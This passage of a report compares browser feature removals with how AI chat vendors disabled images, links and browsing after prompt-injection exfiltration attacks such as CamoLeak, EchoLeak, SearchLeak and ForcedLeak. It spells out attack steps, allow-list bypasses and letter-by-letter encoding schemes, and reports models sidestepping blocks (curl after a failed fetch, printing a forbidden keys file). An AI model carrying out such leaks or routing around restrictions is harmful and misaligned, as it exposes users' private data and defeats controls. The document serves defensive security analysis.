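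Disabling SharedArrayBuffer slowed attacks but did not prevent them. In March 2021, Google published a demonstration of a Spectre attack in Chrome that did not need SharedArrayBuffer. A variant that used only a very coarse clock still read about 60 bytes a second, which is enough to steal a short password. Isolation provided the lasting protection, and removing the feature gave engineers time to build it. This is the clearest example of removal followed by redesign, but it depended on two unusual advantages: few people missed the feature while it was gone, and all the major browser makers wanted it back.

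### XSLT

None of the major browser makers plans to bring back XSLT. XSLT is a language for turning XML into something readable, usually a web page. XML is a format for storing data in labeled fields, which programs can read more easily than people can. For example, a news feed is an XML file, and an XSLT stylesheet can make it appear in a browser as a list of headlines. XSLT became a standard in 1999, and browsers never supported its later versions.

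Chrome processes XSLT with libxslt, a library written in C, which does not stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker who finds a bug that allows this can sometimes use it to run their own code, and any website can give the library a file to process. Mason Freed, the Chrome engineer who proposed removing XSLT, writes that libxslt had no maintainer for about six months of 2025 and that XSLT had been the source of several recent high-profile exploits.

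The other reason was low use. Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* puts XSLT use at about 0.02% of page loads. In Freed's proposal, the scripting interface to XSLT averaged about 0.05% and varied between 0.01% and 0.1%, while stylesheet links inside XML files accounted for only about 0.001%. At 0.05%, the scripting interface was at 50 times the usual limit for removal. Freed argued that the security risk to all Chrome users outweighed the breakage for a few, so in this case that risk did make Google more willing to break sites.

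Chrome switched off XSLT in version 158 on November 17, 2026, the date Freed had proposed 13 months earlier. Exemptions for registered websites and managed company computers last until August 17, 2027. In early November, Edge had switched it off only in preview versions, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Edge 157 Stable* (2026). Edge 159 is due to switch it off for everyone in mid-December, and the exemption for companies is due to end with version 176 in summer 2027. The makers of Firefox and Safari support the removal but have not published dates, according to WinFuture's *Google und Microsoft streichen XSLT* (2026).

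The exemptions leave some of the danger in place. Microsoft's *Control the availability of the XSLT feature* describes a single on/off setting for the whole browser, so a company that turns XSLT on for one internal program also lets every outside website reach the old library. Google's exemption for individual sites is narrower, and Google can withdraw it from a site that abuses it. But Van Goethem and Joosen thought the same kind of exemption for Application Cache would probably not prevent targeted attacks.

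### The replacement script and its limits

Freed wrote a script that does the same job as the built-in feature. It uses WebAssembly, so the browser confines it like any other code on a page. Most site owners can add it with a single line. Freed also made a browser extension containing the script, for people who want to read pages whose owners haven't added it.

Freed's tests suggest that most sites that use XSLT will still work without it. About 75% of the tested sites showed no visible damage, often because they had other code to fall back on. The script repaired 82% of the rest, leaving about 4.5% of the tested sites that need more than a one-line fix. The main obstacle is a security rule that stops scripts from reading files on other websites unless those sites allow it.

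The script also helps only pages that somebody still maintains. In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, Norm Tovey-Walsh (2025) argues that the change will break perhaps tens of thousands of pages, some of which nobody can repair because the project has ended or the author has died. Tovey-Walsh works for Saxonica, which sells XSLT software. The company has an interest in the language's reputation, but it could also gain customers from the removal because it sells a version that runs as JavaScript. The extension can make some abandoned pages readable again, but only for visitors who know it exists.

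### Who bears the cost

Feed publishers lose the readable version of their feeds. The owner of a small website, replying to Freed's proposal, said that formatting a feed for human visitors seemed impossible without XSLT. Chris Harrelson, another Chrome engineer, answered that the owner could add the replacement script. The owner objected that adding it might break the rules for XML documents, and asked why every publisher should have to do work that the browser could do automatically. Programs that collect news from feeds are unaffected because they read the XML directly.

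The same is true of sitemaps, the XML files that list a website's pages for search engines. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an article that the site labels as written by AI, reports a check of 50 well-known New Zealand websites six days after the switch-off. The check found 36 readable sitemaps, and nine of them, including those of the national statistics office and two banks, used XSLT and now appeared in Chrome as raw code. The damage is cosmetic, since search engines never used the formatted version. Much of it will also disappear without site owners doing anything. Yoast, a popular add-on for the publishing system WordPress, stopped using XSLT in its sitemaps the day after Chrome's change, and WordPress planned to do the same in a release scheduled for December 8.

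Businesses with older software can lose much more. The Access Group sells Mosaic, a records system for social care. In *Browser changes affecting Mosaic forms*, Willson warns customers that without XSLT, every form in older versions will appear as a blank screen and its data will be inaccessible. Upgrading fixes this because the latest version no longer needs XSLT. Until customers upgrade, Willson recommends the Edge policy that keeps XSLT on. Microsoft has a similar problem with RD Web Access, a page employees use to open their work computers or programs remotely. WindowsForum's *KB5130994* (2026) reported in October that the page can fail to load without XSLT and that a fix was still pending.

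These cases show that a feature's share of page loads is a poor measure of its importance. A form that a social worker opens a few times a day accounts for a tiny fraction of the pages Chrome loads, but the social worker may be unable to work without it.

Removing a browser feature is hardest on makers of devices that cannot be updated. In *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, Kharichev (2026) wrote on behalf of a company that supports routers for homes and small businesses, asking Google to keep XSLT. The company has used XSLT since 2011 to display XML data as control pages. The devices stay in service for 7 to 15 years, and many cannot receive new software. Kharichev said that building a second interface would require rewriting many internal tools and would introduce new security risks.

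Freed replied that communication between machines would continue to work because Chrome was not removing XML. For the control pages, the company could add the replacement script or, where it could not change the device, ask users to install the extension. Freed also pointed out that a browser that could not be updated would keep XSLT. That would be bad for security, because the browser would also miss every later patch, and Chrome 158 alone contained 204 security fixes. The extension is safer, but it leaves thousands of router owners to fix a problem they did not cause and may not understand.

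### Whether Google should have paid for a repair

When Freed said that the Chrome team did not have the resources to update its XSLT code, critics replied that Google had trillions of dollars. The web developer Eric Meyer (2025) argues in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* that the Chrome team receives a tiny fraction of Google's money, cannot decide how much it gets, and has to choose where its limited staff will do the most good. He also notes that someone at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had raised the idea of removing XSLT before Freed published it, and that no browser maker was keen to keep the code.

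Meyer's argument explains the Chrome team's decision, but it does less to excuse Google, which could have given the team more money or paid someone to maintain libxslt. A better answer to the critics is that other browser makers also wanted to stop supporting XSLT, including Mozilla, which is far smaller than Google. Google would also have had to keep paying for repairs, because an old library that processes untrusted files needs maintenance for as long as it stays in the browser.

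Critics suggested building the replacement script into Chrome. Firefox already displays PDF files with a script of this kind. Old pages would keep working, and Google could still remove the dangerous library. Harrelson answered that, for many technical reasons, building in and maintaining the script would be much harder than it might seem, but did not list the reasons. The critics still have a fair point, because the security argument justifies removing libxslt from the browser but does not settle whether Google or thousands of site owners should do the work of replacing it. Another participant asked whether XSLT could return if someone solved the security problems, perhaps by rewriting the code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Freed said this was not the plan.

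## Images, links and diagrams in AI chat

Displaying images in an AI chat can be dangerous even when the code has no bugs, unlike XSLT, which was dangerous because the code behind it was old and buggy. When a web page contains an image, the browser normally fetches it without asking the reader. This rarely matters on an ordinary website, because the owner chose the image. In a chat product, the model writes the image's address, and anyone who can add text to the model's input may influence what it writes.

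### How an image sends data out

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a few brackets and punctuation marks turn a web address into a link or an image. The chat program converts this into a web page. An attack then takes four steps:

1. The model reads an email, file or web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
2. Following them, the model finds some private text and writes the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the private text at the end.
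3. The chat program turns the address into an image on the page.
4. The user's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the full address.

The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing unusual. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the user only has to ask an ordinary question. A link can carry data in the same way, but the data isn't sent until the user clicks it.

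Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, lists earlier cases of the flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Google NotebookLM, Amazon Q and Writer.com. Vendors cannot reliably prevent the first two steps, for the same reasons that they cannot patch prompt injection, so the fixes that matter act on the last two.

### Checking each address

OpenAI learned of the problem in early April 2023 and began to address it that December. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the first fix worked. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which replied whether the address was safe. If it was not, the browser didn't request the image.

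This took little away from users, who could still see images from many outside sites. But OpenAI did not disclose the server's criteria, and some of the results looked arbitrary. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on one site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d". Rehberger then got ChatGPT to send out the word "hi" as two images, one per letter.

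Leaking text this way was slow, and OpenAI could have noticed the odd series of requests in its logs. Rehberger suggested allowing only one or a few images in each answer. The check ran in the web page, and the iPhone app did not have it yet, so the app was as vulnerable as before.

### Allow-lists and plain text

Other vendors limited images to sites approved in advance. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes. GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, applied the same idea to its programming assistant, Copilot Chat, in June 2024. A researcher had shown that the version in the code editor VS Code could leak a programmer's code. GitHub responded by blocking images from untrusted domains, so users could see only those from approved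 sites.

Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's Gemini models, had no such policy in August 2024. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* demonstrates an attack in which someone uploads employee performance reviews, one of which contains hidden instructions. The model then puts a summary of each of the other employees' reviews in the address of an invisible image. Google's security team gave no date for a fix, so Rehberger contacted a Google employee publicly on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was showing image tags as plain text.

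This removal was simple, and no one had to maintain a list of approved sites, but an image in the model's reply now appeared as a line of code. Rehberger had previously reported a similar leak in AI Studio, and this time succeeded by asking for an image in HTML, the language of web pages, instead of Markdown.

### CamoLeak and the end of images in Copilot Chat

GitHub had a more elaborate defense on its website. Project descriptions on GitHub often include images from other sites. GitHub loads these through Camo, a proxy server that fetches each image and passes it on, so the reader's browser contacts only GitHub. When someone saves text with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that includes a signature, a code that only GitHub can generate. Camo ignores any address without a valid signature. A model cannot generate signatures, so it could not get Camo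 to fetch a new outside address with stolen text in it.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a way around this, which the company found in June 2025. The attacker had GitHub sign a separate address for each letter and symbol in advance, then hid the list in a comment on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot spelled out private text as a row of invisible images. Camo requested the images from the attacker's server in order, so the attacker could read the text from the requests. In tests, Legit Security obtained the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. It also got Copilot to search a victim's code for cloud service keys and send them out. The company rated the vulnerability 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

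The signatures worked as intended, in that Copilot never produced one of its own. It leaked information through its choice of addresses, as ChatGPT had in Rehberger's test 18 months earlier. If a model can choose among *n* images whose owner sees every request, each request can reveal up to log₂ *n* bits. A letter or digit has 36 possible values, so it takes a little over five bits. The nine addresses that passed ChatGPT's check would be enough to send any text at two requests per character, and even two addresses would be enough at six requests per character, provided every request reached the attacker. A proxy or check that still lets the model choose among addresses slows theft but does not prevent it.

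On August 14, 2025, GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked the use of Camo for such leaks. That block alone would have stopped this attack. Turning off all images also prevented image-based leaks through any other address on GitHub's allow-list.

GitHub had been adding image features to Copilot Chat until shortly before the removal. On June 25, GitHub's *Improved attachments and larger context in Copilot Chat in public preview* (2025) announced that users could attach up to four images to a question and preview web pages that contained outside images. After August, Copilot could no longer show a chart or a screenshot in an answer. The loss is probably modest, because people use Copilot mainly to read and write code, but it matters to anyone whose project documentation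 relies on diagrams.

Images do not appear to have returned to Copilot's answers, but GitHub has expanded users' ability to send images to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026), users on every plan can attach images and PDF files to their questions on the website, in VS Code and in the command-line version. An attached image can contain hidden instructions, but it doesn't make the user's browser contact an attacker's server, so GitHub could expand this feature without reopening the CamoLeak route.

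### How allow-lists fail

Camo was on GitHub's allow-list because GitHub ran it. Salesforce's list failed because it still included an expired domain, which researchers at Noma Security bought. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that without a way past the list, the theft "would have been impossible". The list was sound when Salesforce wrote it, but domains can change owners, so somebody has to keep checking it.

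ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to July 28, 2025, and Salesforce's stricter control, Trusted URLs, to September 8. Dataconomy (2025) reports that under the new control, customers have to list the outside addresses their agents depend on, such as knowledge bases or feedback forms hosted by Google, or write them into the agent's instructions. Until they do, the agent may be unable to give out a link it needs for its job.

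Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain that Google has always owned. Google also hosts its forms there, and anyone can create one. A form accepts answers written into its web address, so requesting that address submits the form. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security problems, describes how a hidden instruction in one email made the assistant present such an address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the contents of the user's other emails to the attacker's form. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single answer, and in another test it obtained parts of more than 40.

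PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman on the night of Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released the first fix on Tuesday. It fixed its other products by December 18, and released more fixes in January 2026 after further findings from PromptArmor. Users lost the affected features for a while, but those features could no longer expose their emails while the engineers worked.

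The same trick worked the following spring on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the company had expanded to handle everyday tasks such as sorting email. OpenAI had known about image leaks for three years. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that a malicious email could make the agent send the contents of other emails to a Google form through an image. PromptArmor told OpenAI on April 21, 2026, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time PromptArmor published its report a month later. A Salesforce customer who adds Google's forms to the list of trusted addresses should probably consider whether the same leak could happen there.

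### Links in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft removed links from Microsoft 365 Copilot, repeatedly had to close other routes for stealing data, and then brought links back under new rules. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* showed how a malicious email could make the assistant search a user's other messages and display a link containing what it found. The stolen text was in invisible characters, so the link looked harmless.

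By that September, Copilot was replacing links with the notice "An external link was removed to protect your privacy." DanRNeumann (2024), in *CoPilot "An external link was removed to protect your privacy"*, complained on Microsoft's forum after asking only for a spreadsheet of made-up data. Another user replied in February 2025 that Copilot was removing links to their own emails, calendar entries and Teams chats, none of which were external. Park (2024), in *Copilot*, gives an example in which Copilot recommended a source but put the notice in place of its address. This was a serious loss for an assistant whose main job is finding things in a company's files, because users who can't open a source can't easily check the answer.

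In the spring of 2025, Microsoft stopped removing links from Copilot Chat answers if they appeared in the material Copilot had used for the answer (UrjaGandhi, 2025, *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*). Microsoft also began checking links when users click them, with a fuller check for customers who have its email security product and a basic one for everyone else.

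This was a removal followed by a redesign. The first rule is the most important because a link that Copilot copies unchanged from a document cannot contain private text that the model has added. Anthropic's web_fetch tool follows much the same principle when it refuses addresses the model composed. An attacker could still put many links in one email and learn something from which one the user clicked, but a single click reveals very little. The check at the moment of clicking helps mainly against sites already known to be malicious.

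### Four leaks and their fixes

Four ways of getting data out of Microsoft's assistants became public between June 2025 and June 2026, in addition to the preview pane that Rehberger reported.

| Leak | What carried the data | Dates | Type of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Images and links in a notation the filters missed | Reported January 2025, fixed by June 2025 | Patch |
| Mermaid diagrams | A clickable link inside a diagram | Reported August 15, 2025, fixed September 26, 2025 | Removal of links from diagrams |
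| Copilot Cowork messages | Images in messages from the agent to the user | Published May 2026 | No fix announced |
| SearchLeak | An image that loaded before the filter ran | Published June 2026, after the fix | Patch |

Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how EchoLeak got past several defenses. Researchers at Aim Labs evaded Microsoft's prompt injection filter by wording their email as though it were addressed to a human employee. Copilot also filtered images and showed links only to approved internal sites, but Microsoft had forgotten to cover Markdown's second way of writing both, which puts the address on a separate line. The last defense, a Content Security Policy, allowed every address under teams.microsoft.com, including a service that forwarded requests to any site on the internet.

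Microsoft apparently fixed the flaw with a patch, since Copilot continued to display links and some images. Users therefore lost nothing, but Copilot still relied on filters and a broad allow-list, which SearchLeak bypassed a year later.

An attack using Mermaid, a notation for drawing flowcharts from text, led to the removal of a feature. Copilot could put clickable links in these charts. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) describes the attack, by the researcher Adam Logue, which began with a spreadsheet containing instructions in white text. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot retrieved recent emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. The button's link contained the encoded emails, so clicking it sent them to the attacker.

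Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, it confirmed the problem on September 8, and the fix followed less than three weeks later. Copilot still draws diagrams, but users can no longer click on anything in them. Users lost little, because a flowchart is nearly as useful without links and Copilot can put any link they need in the text next to it. Making diagrams unclickable would not have stopped an earlier attack on the coding tool Cursor, in which a Mermaid diagram loaded an outside image without a click.

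The SearchLeak attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot's search page accepts a query as part of its address, and the assistant treated that query as instructions, so a victim who clicked the link set off a search of their own mailbox. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains that Microsoft's filter made images harmless only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared and sent the data before the filter ran.

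The browser still would not load an image from an unknown site, so the researchers used Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the allow-list. When Bing searches for pictures similar to one on the web, it fetches whatever address it receives. The browser therefore contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Taler, of the security company Varonis, recommends filtering when content is displayed and checking allow-lists for sites that fetch addresses on request, since any of them could be used to send data out. Few administrators could easily tell which sites do that. Bing, Teams and Google Docs each host many services under one domain, and one of those services was enough to leak the data in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Superhuman case.

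A few weeks later, Microsoft added images to Copilot's answers in a safer form. Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot now shows images from your files and meetings* (2026) reports that in mid-July Copilot began showing charts, slides and other pictures from an organization's files and meetings. These are the images an office worker is most likely to want. Loading them from the organization's own storage should also keep image requests from reaching an outside attacker.

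### An image in another program

Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across Microsoft's office products, leaked data through images that never appeared in the chat. It asks for permission before sending an email or a Teams message, unless the recipient is the user. Data could leak even when the user was the only recipient, because the message could contain an image from an outside server, which Outlook or Teams requested when the user opened the message.

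In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the malicious instructions took up five lines of an 81-line skill file, a set of directions that users can download to teach the agent a task. The agent created download links that work for anyone who has them and put the links in an image's address, which let the attacker download entire files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models PromptArmor used, searched for recent documents more thoroughly and so exposed more of them.

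PromptArmor attributes the problem to the product's design and mentions no fix from Microsoft. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that in August 2026 Microsoft confirmed it had fixed a different vulnerability, in a service that copies files in and out of the agent's protected workspace.

Administrators can protect files by blocking downloads, but users can then view those files only in a browser. They can't print them, keep copies on their computers or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft could prevent this leak with far less disruption by blocking outside images in messages that an agent writes, since few people would miss those images. It could also require approval for every message, but frequent requests might teach users to click without reading, as the macro warnings did.

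### Vendors that kept links

Google removed outside images from its Gemini assistant but kept links. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, reported to Google on October 5, 2025, that a link could still carry private data out. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and added that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug and fell outside its program for rewarding researchers.

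Google has a reasonable case for keeping links, because users need them to check an assistant's answers. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot complained when many of its links disappeared. An attacker also has to persuade someone to click. Google does remove links to sites that its Safe Browsing service flags as malicious, although this doesn't help against a domain the attacker has just registered. Checkmarx accepts Google's decision but thinks users deserve a warning about the risk.

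"Infeasible" still seems too strong. Five months earlier, Microsoft had announced its rule of keeping links that appear in the source material. Gemini would lose some useful links under such a rule, such as a link to a museum's website when the model produces the address from its training rather than a search. It could show those addresses as plain text for the user to copy, or link only to the site's front page with nothing added to the address.

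Microsoft also rejected a report from Checkmarx about images. Checkmarx had shown that a malicious web article could make Copilot Chat send out a secret key from a programmer's computer, and that the request went out even though no picture appeared. On November 4, 2025, Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. It said the attack required several actions that users do not take by default, did not work reliably in every environment, and involved warnings meant to reduce the risk. Microsoft also assumes that people at work review and trust the code they run. Checkmarx, however, says the user only has to have the assistant read the article, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account. Checkmarx expects Microsoft to leave links unchanged as well.

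A vendor can make different decisions for different products. Google had changed AI Studio within a day to show image tags as text. But in November 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, leaked data through Markdown images, and said Google had classed this as intended behavior. Willison notes that Google's page for security researchers soon listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue. Google was working on a fix and would not pay for further reports in the meantime.

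## Web browsing, plugins and network access in AI assistants

An agent that browses the web, like the one in Antigravity, can send data out by opening an attacker's address itself, without needing an image. It also reads text that anyone could have written, so a page can supply malicious instructions and the agent's next request can deliver the stolen data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that the user may not notice, since the agent can make the request in the background.

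Researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated both risks on Fellou, a rival browser with a built-in agent. They only had to tell Fellou to visit a test page, whose text Willison reproduces. The page contained instructions to open the user's Gmail account, read the subject of the latest email and then open a web address containing that subject.

The browser tool in Google's Antigravity opened only sites on an allow-list, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a guide to connecting business software. The instructions got Google's model to collect a programmer's keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to webhook.site.

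### Browse with Bing

The first major withdrawal of browsing was over access to paywalled articles, not either of these risks. In May 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers a test version of Browse with Bing, which let the model search the web and read pages. Its training data ended in September 2021, so ChatGPT had previously had little information about later events. In late June, users noticed that the new feature could show them the text of paywalled articles. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023) reports that OpenAI switched it off on July 3 "out of an abundance of caution", saying it wanted to "do right by content owners".

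The trigger was therefore a copyright problem. Publishers were losing control of articles they sold, but nobody had broken into ChatGPT or stolen a user's data. Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose*, adds that the feature had bypassed privacy settings, though OpenAI's public notice mentioned only content owners. Lazzaro also notes that people could still get current information in the meantime from other sources, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used the same GPT-4 model.

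Schwartz reports in *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago* that browsing returned on September 27. ChatGPT now followed robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website they may read. It also identified itself when it requested a page, so a site could turn it away. The redesign benefited site owners, but it did not address hostile text or private data in web addresses, and a malicious site had no reason to turn ChatGPT away.

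Site owners now widely use robots.txt files to block AI companies' programs, and users lose access to pages as a result. For *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) read the robots.txt files of 35 mostly British websites that people use for everyday research. In September 2026, eleven of them, including the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and Amazon's British shop, blocked the program that fetches pages when someone asks Claude a question. Seven others blocked only the program that collects training data. Saxton chose the sites by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the web as a whole.

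Anthropic also has its own blocklist. Claude Code, its programming tool, checks each site's name against the list before requesting a page. It blocked the BBC's site even though the BBC's robots.txt file blocked only the crawler that collects training data. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for the list, so when a page won't open, users can't easily tell whether the publisher or Anthropic blocked it.

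### Which addresses Claude may open

Anthropic protects users' data with a narrower measure, restricting which web addresses its web_fetch tool can open. According to its developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, the tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, a web search or certain tools the developer has connected.

The tool therefore refuses any address the model has just composed, such as one with private text added. Willison tested the version in the Claude app in September 2025 and found the same limits. The address apparently had to match one in the user's message exactly.

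Willison was less happy with the rule that any address in a user's message is acceptable. A developer who builds an email program on Claude may well paste each incoming email into what the software treats as the user's message, so a stranger's links would count as the user's own. The risk is limited because a link the stranger wrote in advance can't contain data the stranger doesn't yet have. The rule becomes dangerous when the stranger supplies many links and the model can choose among them.

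Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and recommends the tool only for trusted settings or data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also cap the number of pages Claude opens, which is unlimited by default, or allow only certain domains. Willison considers the domain list much stronger protection, as long as none of the domains can pass data to an attacker. It is hard to be sure of that, as the image leaks in Teams, Bing and Google Docs showed.

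### Spelling out a name through links

The original rule had another, more serious exception. Claude could also open links in pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that claimed that Cloudflare protected it from abuse, as it does many real sites. The site told AI assistants that they had to identify their user before continuing, and that because of the limits on web_fetch, they would have to do it one letter at a time.

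The first page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. When Claude opened one, the server generated another page with links for the next letter, and so on until Claude had spelled out the name. The rule allowed every request because each link was on a page that Claude had already fetched. Paul's server recorded the requests, which revealed the personal details that Claude remembered from earlier conversations.

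Paul showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to find. Site owners need this kind of identification to control automated visitors, and OpenAI adopted similar openness in 2023 to satisfy publishers, but it can also help attackers target specific assistants.

Anthropic said it paid no reward because its own staff had already found the problem. It then stopped Claude from following links in fetched pages. Limiting the number of links would have been a milder fix, but it would not have prevented every leak. Such a limit could let Claude read a cited source, which takes one or two steps, while preventing it from spelling out a name, which takes a dozen. But if an attacker's page has links for a thousand cities and Claude opens the one for the user's city, that single request reveals where the user lives.

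Search results still give the model some choice of addresses. An attacker would need to get many pages into the search engine and have Claude's searches return them to exploit this. That is much harder than putting a thousand links on one page, though a determined attacker might manage it for a few pages.

### Tasks that Claude can no longer do

Many ordinary tasks depend on following a link. A user might give Claude a shop's web address and ask about its refund policy, which is usually one click from the front page. Claude can read the front page but can't open the link to the policy. It also can't go from a news article to the study it cites, open the second page of a long article or work through a software manual from its table of contents.

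The ban on composing web addresses also prevents other tasks. Many public services take queries through the address, such as coordinates for a weather forecast or a book title for a library search. A person can often find last year's edition of an annual report by changing the year in the address, but Claude can't do this even when the pattern is obvious.

When a user names a page without giving its address, such as a shop's refund policy, Claude can often search for it and open the result, as Anthropic's guide suggests. This fails when the search engine doesn't list the page, because it is new or its owner has kept it out of search results. The user can then paste the address into the chat. That is easy for one page, but someone who wants Claude to check a report's 40 sources might have to paste in most of the addresses.

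Users may also blame the security rule for failures that have other causes. The tool doesn't run JavaScript, which many sites use to build their pages. Saxton's tests of Claude Code, which has the same limitation, returned a heading and an empty frame for the travel site Skyscanner.

### OpenAI's rule for its agents

The rule OpenAI described in January 2026, which is the basis of the Safe Url check, lets agents follow more links. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, which a separate program collects by scanning the web without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. An agent can automatically open any address that exactly matches one in the index. Otherwise, ChatGPT either has the agent try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

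OpenAI reasoned that an address already public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. It considered using a list of trusted sites instead but saw two problems. Many reputable sites have addresses that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which would affect users the same way the old macro warnings did.

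Anthropic's rule depends on how a web address entered the conversation, while OpenAI's depends on whether the address was already public. As published, the two rules lead to different results for the same page.

| Address | Claude's web_fetch | ChatGPT's agents |
|---|---|---|
| A page that a search returned | Opens it | Open it if the index contains it |
| A link in a page the assistant has just read | Refuses | Open it if the index contains it |
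| An address to which the model has added private text | Refuses | Try another site or warn the user |
| A new or unlisted page whose address the user supplied | Opens it | May warn the user first |

OpenAI's rule is more convenient for research, because an index is likely to contain most of the pages that a published article links to, but less so for pages meant for one person, such as a parcel-tracking page. The warning also leaves the final decision to the user, who can judge whether they expected to visit a site but is unlikely to recognize encoded text in a long address.

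The OpenAI rule on its own also seems weaker against attacks like Paul's. An attacker could publish a page for each of a thousand cities and wait for OpenAI to index them. If an agent later opened the page for the user's city, the rule would allow it because the address was in the index, and the attacker would learn where the user lived. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, and it also relies on monitoring and on training its models to resist prompt injection. Those measures might catch such an attack, but Anthropic's stricter rule would block it even if nothing detected it, unless a search had returned the page or the address was already in the user's message.

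### Other ways onto the network

Limiting a browsing tool gives little protection if the model can reach the network with another tool. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer, including curl, a standard program for downloading web pages. Saxton quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that blocking the built-in fetch tool "doesn't prevent network access" if Claude Code can still run commands.

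Using curl also bypasses a safeguard. For most pages, Claude Code's fetch tool uses a separate model call to read the page and return only an answer, so the model that can run commands never sees the original text. Saxton thinks this separation is partly a security measure. In August 2026, *The Register* reported a demonstration in which Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarize a website. The fetch tool failed, so the model downloaded the page with curl, read instructions hidden in it and ran the attacker's code. The attack worked up to 80% of the time, though Rehberger noted that the number of trials was small.

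In the Antigravity attack, Google's model got around a file restriction in much the same way. The product blocked it from opening the file containing the cloud keys, so it ran a command that printed the file's contents. In both cases, the model found another way to complete its task, one that the attacker would otherwise have had to find.

A more reliable approach is to restrict all traffic leaving the agent's workspace, whichever tool produces it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, did this with a default allow-list of domains. Willison describes how PromptArmor defeated it in January 2026. The list included Anthropic's developer service, which accepts file uploads. PromptArmor's instructions included the key to an attacker-controlled account, and the agent uploaded the user's files there. Like GitHub's Camo, the service was on the list because it belonged to the vendor.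 A domain allow-list can't distinguish between two customers of the same service, so Anthropic would also have to check which account the agent was using.

### ChatGPT plugins and their successors

ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, gave the model access to other companies' online services. One could look up flights, for example, and another could read web pages. Users could turn on up to three at once, so they could combine a plugin that read untrusted text with one that had access to private data, even if the two developers did not know of each other.

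Rehberger demonstrated the danger in May 2023 by having ChatGPT read a malicious web page through one plugin. The page's instructions made ChatGPT use another plugin, from the automation company Zapier, to retrieve the user's email. In March 2024 Salt Labs, the research team of the company Salt Security, published several more familiar kinds of flaws. One could let an attacker install a malicious plugin on a victim's account, and another could give an attacker access to the victim's private code on GitHub. Patches could correct these mistakes in how the plugins handled installation and sign-in, but not the weakness that Rehberger had used.

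OpenAI stopped users from starting new conversations with plugins on March 19, 2024, and ended existing ones on April 9. By then it had introduced custom GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose, and had opened a store for them. OpenAI presented the change as a move to a better and far more popular product. Users had made hundreds of thousands of GPTs, compared with about a thousand plugins.

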